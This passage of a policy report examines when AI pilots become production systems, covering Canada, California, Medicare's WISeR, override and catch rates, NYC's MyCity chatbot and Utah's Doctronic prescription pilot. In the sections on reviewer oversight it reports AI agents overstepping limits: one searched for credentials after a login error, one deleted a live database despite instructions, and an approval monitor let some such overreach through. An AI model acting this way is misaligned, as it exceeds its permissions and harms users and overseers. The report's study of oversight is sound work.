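Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019 and has since amended, covers systems that federal departments use to make administrative decisions or to support the officials who make them. It applies to systems in production and excludes those in test environments. Before putting a system into production, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire that scores the system from level I (little impact) to level IV (very high impact), with stricter requirements at higher levels.

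The directive draws the line differently from M-25-21. In the ordinary engineering sense, a test environment is separate from the systems that handle real cases. A small trial, however short, is not in a test environment if it helps to decide real people's claims, so the natural reading is that the directive applies to it. On that reading, the benefits office would have had to complete an impact assessment before its first 500 claims, instead of having to work out in the eighth month whether it now needed one.

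The department could still run the system in shadow mode without meeting the full duties, even on live data. If officials never see the output, the system neither makes a decision nor supports one. The duties would begin when the department showed the output to its caseworkers.

The disadvantage is that a department has to do the paperwork before it knows whether the tool is any good. The scoring reduces this problem for low-impact systems, which face relatively few requirements. It does not help much with short trials of high-impact systems, where the case for an exemption is strongest.

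### California: a new permit for each step

California requires separate permits for testing and deploying driverless cars, which avoids the question of when a test becomes normal use. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without a driver, and a third for deployment, which means making the vehicles available to the public outside a test. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

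To test vehicles without a driver, a company must certify that it has tested them under controlled conditions that resemble the roads, weather and speeds in which it intends to use them. It must also maintain a communication link with each vehicle, give the police a plan for dealing with the vehicles, and notify local authorities in the test area. It cannot charge the public for rides under a DMV testing permit.

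For years the rules set no minimum mileage for moving to the next permit, but in April 2025 the DMV proposed one. At each testing phase, a company would have to complete 50,000 miles with ordinary cars, or 500,000 with heavy vehicles such as trucks, before applying for the next permit. A mileage threshold gives everyone the same number to check, but it is weak evidence about rare accidents. Human drivers in the United States are involved in roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a car could finish 50,000 miles without incident and still be much more dangerous than a human. The threshold therefore works better as a minimum amount of experience, and the DMV has to judge safety on other evidence as well.

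The regulator can also suspend permits. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her while pulling over. Later that month the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the suspension moved it back to the first step.

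The four designs differ most in what happens if nobody does anything:

| | US federal pilots (M-25-21) | EU real-world testing | Canada's directive | California driverless testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on scale | "Limited", with no number | Places and people named in the plan | None, since small trials on real decisions get no exemption | Roads and conditions named in the permit application |
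| Limit on time | "Limited", with no number | Six months, plus up to six more after notification | None | The term of the permit |
| Who certifies | The department's own chief AI officer | A national authority, whose silence can count as approval | The department, through a published impact assessment | The DMV, relying partly on the company's certifications |
| Consent | Opt-in and opt-out "when possible" | Informed consent, with an exception for law enforcement | Not required, but people must receive notice | Passengers choose to ride, but other road users have no choice |
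| Default at expiry | None stated | The test ends, and further use counts as putting the system into service | Not applicable, because the duties already apply | The company must renew the permit or stop, and needs a new permit to deploy |

A company in the EU or California that forgets its deadline ends up breaking a rule, but a US federal department can keep running a neglected pilot under the same certification, at least until someone argues that the pilot is no longer limited. The department also judges its own pilot, whereas the EU and California involve an outside regulator.

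### WISeR, a six-year test

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, shows how broadly the idea of limited duration can be applied. In June 2025, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, announced the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The model brings AI-assisted prior authorisation to a part of Medicare that had rarely used prior authorisation. In this process, a reviewer checks whether the insurer will cover a treatment before the patient receives it.

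CMS scheduled WISeR to run for six years from January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers a short list of services that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators, and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. It excludes emergency care and services where a delay would put patients at substantial risk. Doctors and hospitals can skip prior authorisation, but a reviewer then examines the claim before Medicare pays it.

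Technology companies carry out the reviews, one in each state. Their software can help approve a request, but under CMS's rules only a licensed clinician can conclude that a request does not meet Medicare's coverage requirements. A provider whose request fails can resubmit it as often as it likes. If it treats the patient anyway and Medicare refuses the claim, the usual appeals are available.

CMS argues that the model protects both patients and taxpayers. It cites an estimate that Medicare spent as much as $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with little or no clinical benefit, some of which, such as unnecessary surgery, can injure people. WISeR does not change what Medicare covers. In CMS's view, it only checks earlier whether a treatment meets existing rules, and a provider with a good record may eventually earn an exemption from the checks.

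Critics, including doctors' groups and members of Congress, object most to how CMS pays the companies. Each company receives a share of the savings from care that Medicare does not pay for, so it can earn more when the clinicians who work for it refuse more care. CMS responds that it adjusts the payments for the quality and timeliness of the reviews, and that it audits the decisions. Those measures reduce the incentive but do not remove it, and their effect depends on how many wrongful refusals the audits detect.

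Critics also point to private Medicare plans, which have used prior authorisation for years. In 2022 the health department's inspector general examined a sample of requests that large private plans had refused, and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. This is good evidence that prior authorisation can block care that patients are entitled to. It is weaker evidence about WISeR, which covers far fewer services and uses different reviewers. The sample was also from 2019 and did not isolate the effect of AI. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee backed an amendment to deny WISeR funding, but CMS launched it in January 2026 as planned.

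WISeR is a model test under the law that governs CMS's Innovation Center, but that does not make it a pilot under M-25-21. M-25-21 covers AI that contractors use on a department's behalf, and it presumes that allocating care in public insurance is a high-impact use. To claim the pilot exemption for the software, CMS would have to argue that a six-year test in six states is limited.

One could make a reasonable case on paper for treating the model as a pilot, because it has an end date, a defined area and a short list of services, which is more than many pilots have. Six years may also be necessary to find out whether refusing a knee operation saves money or merely delays a more expensive one. But millions of people in the six states have this form of Medicare, and a patient there who needs a listed service cannot opt out of the review. The time evaluators need to measure an effect is a poor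 guide to how long patients should go without the full protections. A long test can be scientifically justified and still need production-grade governance from the first day because of its size and consequences.

The end date is also not fixed. The law requires the health secretary to modify or terminate a model that is not expected to improve care or reduce spending, which is a stronger check than anything in the M-25-21 exemption. But the secretary can extend a successful model, or expand it nationwide, through a formal rule. The secretary would base that decision on the model's effects on spending and quality of care, and the law does not require a separate finding on how much authority the software has gained over individual claims.

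## Signs that a pilot has acquired decision authority

Under M-25-21, someone has to notice when a pilot stops being limited, but the memorandum doesn't specify what to measure. Threshold indicators are measurable signs that a pilot has acquired decision authority or production-level consequences. They fall into five groups, and an organisation can find most of them in its system logs, its staff records and the pilot's original approval.

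| Group | Indicator | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Override rate | Divide the outputs that reviewers changed or rejected by all outputs | A low rate fits both an accurate tool and inattentive reviewers |
| Authority | Review time | Take the time between opening and approving a file from the logs | An open file may be unread, and easy cases take little time |
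| Authority | Power to write, pay or send | List the system's permissions and check what it did with them | A tool with no such power can still settle cases through people |
| Consequence | People affected | Count the people whose cases the output touched | The count leaves out how badly an error would hurt each one |
| Consequence | Reversibility | Try to undo a few past outcomes and time it | Correcting a record does not make up for a delay |
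| Dependence | Working fallback | Switch the tool off for a day | A quiet day makes the fallback look better than it is |
| Dependence | Reassigned staff | Compare hours spent on the task before and during the pilot | Staff may have moved for other reasons |
| Dependence | Other systems built on the output | Trace which systems read the output | Copies that staff make by hand leave no trace |
| Exposure | Volume and users | Compare the logs with the approved limits | A large volume of trivial cases may matter little |
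| Exposure | Days past the planned end | Compare today's date with the approval | A pilot with no end date is never late |
| Change | New model, tools or purpose | Compare the current system with the approved one | A supplier may change the model without telling anyone |

### Override rates and unopened files

Suppose a city council pilots a tool that recommends whether to grant or refuse disabled parking permits. The tool makes 400 recommendations a week, and a reviewer must confirm or overturn each one. Reviewers typically overturn 8 a week, an override rate of 2%. The project manager reports that people check every case and that the tool is 98% accurate.

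The logs show that the reviewers opened only 60 of the 400 files and confirmed the other 340 from a list of names and recommendations. The tool therefore settled 85% of the cases without independent review.

If all 8 overrides came from opened files, the reviewers overturned 13% of the recommendations they examined. If they had picked those 60 files at random, we would expect them to have overturned about 45 more by opening the other 340. They probably opened the files that looked doubtful, so the true number is likely lower, but the 2% override rate doesn't show how much lower. The council could estimate it by asking a reviewer to decide a random sample of the unopened cases without seeing the recommendations.

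The override rate is hard to interpret because it depends both on how often the tool is wrong and on how often reviewers notice. If reviewers never overturn a correct recommendation, then:

override rate = error rate × catch rate

An override rate of 2% can mean that the tool is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers catch every error, or that it is wrong in 20% of cases and reviewers catch one error in ten. At 400 cases a week, reviewers correct 8 errors in either situation, but in the second another 72 reach applicants.

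Reviewers who override the AI more often are not necessarily reviewing well, since they might be rejecting sound recommendations. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reading individual cases as well as counting corrections, and checking how much time reviewers have.

The simplest check is often to compare the time that reviews need with the time staff have. If a careful review takes ten minutes, a council with 400 cases a week needs about 67 hours of review time. If it has set aside only ten hours, staff can review 60 files, so the council could have predicted from its staff rota, before the pilot began, that most cases would go through without careful review. The time spent on a single file is weaker evidence, because a reviewer may leave a file open over lunch, and an expert can settle an easy case in a minute.

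*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a person who approves an AI agent's actions and tires as requests accumulate. In this model, requests beyond the reviewer's capacity make the system less safe because they use up attention the reviewer will need to assess a dangerous action.

A tool that can write to records, make payments or send letters without approval can have decision authority however careful its reviewers are. The council needs to check what the tool did as well as which permissions it was granted, because a list of permissions would not show that a tool had looked for other ways to get access. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a coding agent that met a login error partway through a task and began searching the computer for other access credentials without asking permission.

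### Planted errors

To test whether its reviewers check recommendations or rubber-stamp them, the council can mix 50 fictional applications, each with a wrong recommendation, into the queue over several weeks. Someone outside the review team keeps the list and makes sure no fictional case produces a real permit.

The reviewers catch 15 of the 50 planted errors, or 30%. Dividing the 2% override rate on real cases by 30% gives an estimated error rate of 6.7%, or about 27 wrong recommendations a week. The reviewers catch 8 of those and miss about 19. If reviewers in another council with the same caseload and override rate caught 48 of the 50 planted errors, its tool would be making about 8 errors a week, and they would miss fewer than one.

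These estimates are rough because they assume that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones and that every override was correct, and because 50 is a small sample. But the difference between 15 and 48 is much too large to be due to chance, while the two councils' override rates are identical.

The council's reviewers opened 15% of the files and caught about 30% of the planted errors. Opening files at random would have caught at most about 15%, unless some errors were visible from the list. This suggests that the reviewers have some sense of which cases look wrong, but that sense is a poor substitute for reading the files.

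*Counting the Bandages* (2026) found a similar pattern in a test of an AI reviewer. Each AI-written brief contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period or company, and the number of figures the reviewer could look up varied. With no lookups it caught none of the errors. With one it caught 32%, with three 48%, and with nine, enough to check every line, it caught them all. When it had only one lookup, it picked the planted error about twice as often as a random choice would have. The test involved no people, so it is not evidence of how tired or bored staff behave, but it shows how strongly a catch rate can depend on how much the reviewer is able to check.

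A planted-error test teaches the council little if the error is too obvious, such as a fictional applicant who is 200 years old. It is better to base the planted errors on ones found through complaints and appeals, although these leave out the kinds of error that nobody has noticed. Reviewers should know that the council runs such tests, since secret testing could damage trust, but they should not know when. Otherwise they will read more carefully than usual during the test, and the result will not reflect their normal work.

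Testing reviewers with planted errors may also improve their reviewing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey in which people monitoring a reliable machine stopped checking it properly. This happened to experts as well as novices, and training did little to prevent it, but people became vigilant again when the machine's reliability varied. Planted errors create that variation without making the real tool any worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends including cases with known wrong answers in reviewers' training.

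If software filters the cases before people see them, the planted errors have to be added before the filter, because a test that plants them only among the cases that reach a person would miss any errors the filter failed to flag. This matters most inside the companies that build advanced AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff there review less than 0.01% of what the agents do, usually after other AI agents have made a first pass.

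### How oversight loosens with habit

The best evidence on what people do as they get used to an agent comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, it needs the user's approval to run a command or change a file, but users can let it act without approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

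Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and the higher interruption rate is evidence against the idea that people just stop paying attention. But not every interruption is a safety check. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures also don't show whether users caught the errors that mattered.

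Habit may not explain the whole difference. People who reach 750 sessions might have been more trusting from the start, and some users may have taken time to change a default setting they never liked. The agent was also improving. Among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less can be a reasonable response to a better tool, so a falling override rate should be considered alongside a catch rate.

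Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and that many stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which it calls "approval fatigue". The 93% figure has the same weakness as the council's 2%, because most of the requests may have deserved approval.

Anthropic tested the software it built to take over these approvals on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting shared work after a vague request to tidy up. The software let through 17% of them, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The true miss rate may be higher than 17%, because the 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test left out any overreach that nobody noticed. The company's article has no matching figure for users, who accept 93% of requests, so it is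 impossible to tell whether the software is more careful than the average user. Anthropic concedes, however, that it is arguably a step back for anyone who was checking every action properly.

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, can measure errors more directly because the experimenters know the right answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice changed their minds about whether the figure was above 25% in 67 of 560 assessments. Of those changes, 29 corrected a wrong answer and 38 (7% of all assessments) replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make the right-to-wrong changes more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

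That 7% probably understates the problem in an office like the council's. It is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the experts must have followed a larger share of the bad advice. They had also formed their own view before seeing the advice, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research by Buçinca and colleagues that found this order reduces over-reliance. The council's reviewers see the recommendation first and usually see nothing else.

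Experience and training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Incorrect AI advice led to automation bias in 9.0% of the public sample and 3.9% of the cadets. The experiment tested only whether people followed wrong advice, not whether they would miss a problem that the AI failed to mention.

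The override rate also depends on how much effort an override takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work, or when they already viewed AI favourably. An office that requires a written justification for each override but only a click for each approval can therefore expect a lower override rate, however good its tool is.

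A tool can gain or lose authority as people's deference to it changes over time, so a single measurement at the start of a pilot is not enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Stevenson's 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back towards their old habits.

In all of these experiments, people looked at the cases, so the rates of 4% to 9% measure how often people who consider bad advice accept it. They are a poor guide to an office where staff confirm 340 files without opening them. The workload there is a bigger problem than the reviewers' psychology.

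### Consequence, dependence, exposure and change

The authority indicators can show that a tool settles cases, but not how much that matters. To judge that, the council has to count the people affected, not the tool's users. The permit tool might have five users, all reviewers, and still affect about 20,000 applicants a year.

The organisation running the pilot also has to find out which mistakes it could put right. Someone wrongly refused a permit can get one later, but may have missed hospital appointments in the meantime. Staff tend to call an outcome reversible if they can change the record, so instead of relying on their judgement, it is better to try to reverse ten past refusals, time the process, and ask the applicants how the delay affected them.

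Anthropic estimated that 73% of the actions taken by agents on its public platform had a human involved in some way and that only 0.8% were irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 of the roughly one million actions in the sample. Both estimates rely on Claude's classifications of single actions, which it made without seeing what happened afterwards.

A small trial can have large consequences if it touches live systems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a publicised 2025 trial in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing. A stored snapshot made the data recoverable. Without it, the damage would have been permanent, even though the trial had only one user.

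The easiest way for the council to test its dependence on the tool is to switch it off on an ordinary day and ask staff to handle permits by hand. If they cannot find the old guidance, or the queue is still growing a week later, the council has no working fallback. The problem may already be visible in staff records. Handling 400 cases by hand takes about 67 staff hours a week, but the council now has only ten and has given the other staff different work. Staff also lose skill, because the more reliable a tool is, the less practice its overseers get and the harder the cases are when they have to take over.

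A tool can become hard to remove because other systems depend on it, even if staff could manage without it. If the parking enforcement team's software starts using the permit tool's recommendations, a change to the tool can lead to fines for people who never dealt with the permit office. The council can trace most of these connections through access logs, but will miss manual transfers, such as a spreadsheet that someone copies every Friday.

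Volume, user numbers and overdue days are easy to collect, but they are useful mainly when compared with what somebody approved. If the council approved one office for three months and the tool is serving four offices in its tenth month, the approval no longer describes how the tool is used. On their own, the numbers are weak evidence that a pilot has acquired authority. A system in shadow mode can process thousands of cases without any authority, as the Manchester X-ray software did, and a pilot may overrun harmlessly while it waits for an evaluator's report.

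A new model can make the earlier evidence out of date in the same way. The council's catch rate was measured on errors that resembled the old model's mistakes. If the supplier replaces the model, the new one may make fewer mistakes, but of a kind that the reviewers have not learned to spot. A new purpose is a more serious change. If the council began to use the permit recommendations to choose people for fraud investigations, an error could do much more harm even if the software stayed the same.

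### The MyCity chatbot

New York City's MyCity chatbot is a hard case for these indicators because it made no decisions. The city launched it in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions. The NYC Mayor's Office announcement, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), described it as a pilot in beta but promised owners "actionable and trusted information" on complying with regulations and avoiding fines.

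In March 2024 the news outlets The Markup and THE CITY reported that New York City's chatbot was giving illegal advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) recounts that it told users businesses could take a cut of their workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The city kept the chatbot online but displayed the words "a beta product" more prominently and warned people not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it said yes.

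The authority indicators would not have detected any of this. The chatbot had no reviewers, so it had no override rate or review time, and it had no power to write to city records, pay anyone or issue a licence. The legal tests for automated decisions would probably not have covered it either, since the city made no decision about the person asking. New York's own reporting law for algorithmic tools covers those involved in an agency's decision-making, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on discrepancies between state comptroller's audit and agency reports* (2024), so a chatbot that advises the public may not qualify.

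The chatbot's answers could still lead to serious harm. An owner who believed them could break labour law by keeping workers' tips. Nobody knows how many people followed the advice, and it would be hard to find out, because an owner who keeps the tips has no reason to tell the city where the idea came from.

The exposure and change indicators are clearer. The chatbot was open to anyone. The city's chief technology officer told a council hearing that the city had moved it from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (citymeetings.nyc, *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot*, 2024). In March 2025 the city extended it from business questions to city services in general. Both changes happened while it was labeled beta. When the city's auditors asked about the label, officials replied that they had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta (New York City Comptroller, *Audit Report on the New York City Office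 of Technology and Innovation*, 2025), so the test had no planned end.

The city also had trouble establishing how well the chatbot worked. At a hearing in October 2024, recorded in citymeetings.nyc's *Council Member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot* (2024), an official reported fewer errors but had no figure available. A year later, the city and its auditors had figures but disagreed about them. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them (71%) negatively. The city argued that negative feedback was around 2.25% of all responses.

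Dividing the 50 negative ratings by all 2,200 questions gives roughly the city's figure, but this treats everyone who did not respond as satisfied. The council's project manager made the same mistake by counting 340 unopened files as correct. The auditors' 71% may be too high, because annoyed people may be more likely to leave a rating. The true level of dissatisfaction probably lies between the two figures, but neither side could have determined it without checking a random sample of answers.

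The city and the New York City Comptroller disagreed about accuracy for a similar reason. The city claimed more than 95%. The Comptroller used the number of questions people had asked as the denominator, which the city had not done, and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The auditors also asked the chatbot the same question about business waste twice, and it refused to answer the first time but gave a detailed reply the second.

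New York City ended the test for financial and political reasons after more than two years. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said that cutting it could save around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a notice that the "beta test has ended", as The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports. Removing the chatbot seems to have been simple because the city could direct visitors to its ordinary website, which suggests that dependence on it was low.

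The city has been slow to build controls that might have caught the problem earlier. State auditors following up on a 2023 audit found that the city still had to develop requirements for approving AI tools and procedures for monitoring their accuracy, according to Smart Cities Dive. In October 2026, the city proposed rules for businesses' customer service chatbots. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that businesses would have to offer customers a human and avoid repeatedly giving them irrelevant or incorrect answers.

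### Which indicators are enough alone

A single indicator should be enough to classify a pilot as production if it shows directly that the system settles significant cases or that the organisation cannot stop using it. The share of cases that nobody examined is one such indicator. The permit tool settles 85% of its cases alone, so it has decision authority over them, however accurate it proves to be. High accuracy would be a reason to keep using the tool, but refused applicants would still need a way to appeal.

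The same applies to a system that can take significant, irreversible actions without prior approval, and to one that provides a service people need with no working fallback. In both cases, waiting for more evidence means waiting until the harm has happened or the tool can no longer be removed.

A pilot that passes its end date or takes on a new purpose should always get a fresh decision, because the original approval no longer covers its use. Neither change proves that the system has decision authority, since a forgotten tool with no users can also run past its end date, and a new purpose might be a small and harmless trial.

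The remaining indicators need supporting evidence. A low override rate is weak evidence without a catch rate or a record of which files people opened. High volume matters when the consequences are serious. Reassigned staff are a warning sign, which a failed switch-off test confirms. A new model matters most if the organisation still relies on tests of the old one.

The MyCity chatbot would not have met any of the tests that are each enough to require production-grade governance, because it settled no cases, took no irreversible actions and was easy to replace. An organisation therefore also needs at least one combination of tests that does not depend on decision authority, such as public access together with serious harm if people follow the output. Under that rule, MyCity would have needed production-grade governance from launch, including proper testing of its legal answers before anyone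 could use it.

The cut-offs are harder to justify than the choice of indicators. Few people would call a pilot a trial if 85% of its cases went without review, but the right response at 10% is less obvious and should depend on how much harm a wrong outcome would do. An organisation should at least choose its cut-offs before the pilot starts. If it waits until the pilot has run for months, the people choosing them will have a reason to be lenient, because they will be using the tool to clear a backlog.

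## Review checkpoints: handing over authority in stages

Cut-offs chosen in advance are of little use unless someone later compares the pilot with them and acts on the result. A checkpoint is a review, repeated at set times, volumes or events, at which someone decides whether to widen, hold, narrow or withdraw a system's authority. Checkpoints let an organisation hand over authority in stages and use the evidence from each stage to decide on the next.

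### The parts of a checkpoint

A checkpoint has five parts, which the organisation should write down before the pilot starts. For the city council's parking permit tool, they might look like this:

| Part | What to settle in advance | Example for the permit tool |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The date, volume or event that starts the review | Three months, 5,000 recommendations or a new model, whichever comes first |
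| Evidence | What the decider must see, and what counts as a pass | The catch rate on planted errors, and a random sample of cases that staff decided without seeing the recommendation |
| Decider | A person or body independent of the project team | A senior manager from another department, with power to stop the tool |
| Outcomes | What widening, holding, narrowing and stopping would mean | Approve simple renewals alone, carry on as before, handle renewals only, or return to manual work |
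| Default | What happens if nobody decides | After two weeks, a person must read every file again |

A date is the easiest trigger to enforce, but it ignores how much the tool has done. After three months, a rarely used tool may have handled too few cases to judge, while a heavily used one may already have affected thousands of people. A trigger based on the number of cases ties the review to the amount of evidence. An event, such as a new model or a threshold indicator crossing its cut-off, can also start a review. For example, Anthropic has a 24-hour review before a new model is used inside the company.

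The decision-maker should come from outside the project team because people who have spent months on a tool usually want it to succeed. The decision-maker also needs enough knowledge to question the evidence, and the power to act on the answer.

Holding is sensible when evidence is limited, but a pilot that is held at every review is a permanent system under pilot rules, so each hold needs an end date. Stopping is harder once people expect the system, but OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

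A checkpoint also needs a default outcome in case nobody makes a decision, and M-25-21 does not set one. A safe default is to return the system to the last approved stage. This is usually less disruptive than switching the system off, but it only works if the organisation has kept enough trained staff to do the extra reviewing.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah is testing staged authority for prescription renewals. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs a chatbot that can renew prescriptions already written by a licensed clinician. The parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title, and the service went live in January 2026. As long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement's terms, the state's Division of Professional Licensing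 does not enforce certain licensing rules against the company for these renewals.

The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If renewal looks appropriate, a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days goes to a pharmacy. Otherwise the case goes to a physician. The AI cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

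The signed agreement gives the AI more authority in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Rates to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | AI approvals, agreement between physicians and AI, technical success |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
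| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

Phase three also includes a quarterly analysis of the cases that went to a physician and a yearly review of the whole system.

The move from phase one to phase two transfers the most authority. In phase one, a physician can stop a bad renewal before the patient receives the drug, but in phase two the physician may find the mistake only after the patient has started taking it. The move to phase three doesn't change the AI's authority over each renewal, but it makes it much less likely that anyone will notice an error.

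Press accounts of the phases differ from the signed agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires review of all of them. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. This requirement was not in the signed agreement, though it resembles a later amendment. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group.

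The amendment greatly increases the number of reviews required before the whole list of drugs can advance. With nine groups, for example, physicians would review at least 2,250 prescriptions instead of the renewals of 250 patients. The amendment also prevents the company from using its record on allergy tablets to justify less supervision of blood thinners. But it counts prescriptions instead of patients, and Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the AI makes an error about someone's kidney disease, it may repeat the error on each of that person's prescriptions, so 250 prescriptions from 100 people are weaker evidence than 250 from 250 people.

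The agreement has most of the parts of a checkpoint: a volume trigger, a list of evidence and an outside decider, since the state says the AI office must approve the move to phase two. Without approval, the system stays in phase one. Unless the office extends the agreement, it expires after 12 months and the ordinary rules apply again. Either side can end it earlier for any reason.

Doctronic's signed agreement names the rates that the company must report but sets no pass mark for any of them. The state's FAQ says that a clinical AI tool ordinarily has to reach "a numeric agreement rate" with its reviewers before it advances, and that missing a benchmark stops the advance. That is a good rule, but the office could approve phase two at an agreement rate of 91%, or 80%, without breaching the signed agreement.

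### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the remaining 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases, and the share approved by at least one physician rose to 97%. When the AI declined to recommend renewal, physicians judged it right in 69% of cases and too cautious in 31%.

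For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out roughly as follows:

| AI's output | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First physician approved | 655 |
| | First physician wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| | Neither approved | 22 |
| Pass to a physician (280) | Right to pass on | 193 |
| | Overly cautious | 87 |

Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals. Their employer wants to reach phase two. That doesn't show that they were lenient, and they questioned 9% of the renewals, but their figures are not a substitute for the independent review the state has since begun.

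The 97% figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI. The second review could therefore raise the approval rate but never lower it. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a blog post that called the results "very reasonable", quoted the 97% without the 91%. A fairer test would also send a random sample of approved cases to a second physician, without revealing the first decision. If two physicians each independently approved 91% of renewals, 99% of renewals would be approved by at least one of them, but only 83% by both. Real physicians' decisions are not independent, because they tend to find the same cases difficult, but the calculation shows how much the approval rate depends on whether one approval is enough or both are required.

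The results have a reasonable defence. *Healthcare AI*, an undated State of Utah slide deck for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, much of the 9% may reflect ordinary differences between doctors. An analysis of the disagreements also rated their risk as generally mild.

These figures all measure whether a physician would have made the same decision as the AI from the information it gathered. A physician who reads only the AI's summary may not discover that the patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges this problem. A pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has received, but not laboratory results, new diagnoses or a doctor's notes, which matter most for long-term conditions. The memorandum also warns of an unknown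 self-selection bias among users, so the pilot's patients may differ from the people who would use the service later.

The sample was also small, according to Fierce Healthcare, though neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. If there were 250 requests, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals and physicians would have agreed with about 164. The 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate would then run from about 86% to 94%, so it would be unclear whether the true rate met a pass mark of 90%.

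### The call to suspend the pilot

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the programme immediately. The board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, had learned about the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because someone has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether side effects have appeared and whether the drug still works. The American College of Physicians similarly pointed out that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient's condition is getting worse.

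The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician reviewed every refill. It added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

The state's reply is convincing for phase one, when the AI cannot issue anything alone, but it does not answer the board's main objection about what happens when the review before issue ends. The promise to act on missed benchmarks is also weak if nobody has decided what counts as missing one.

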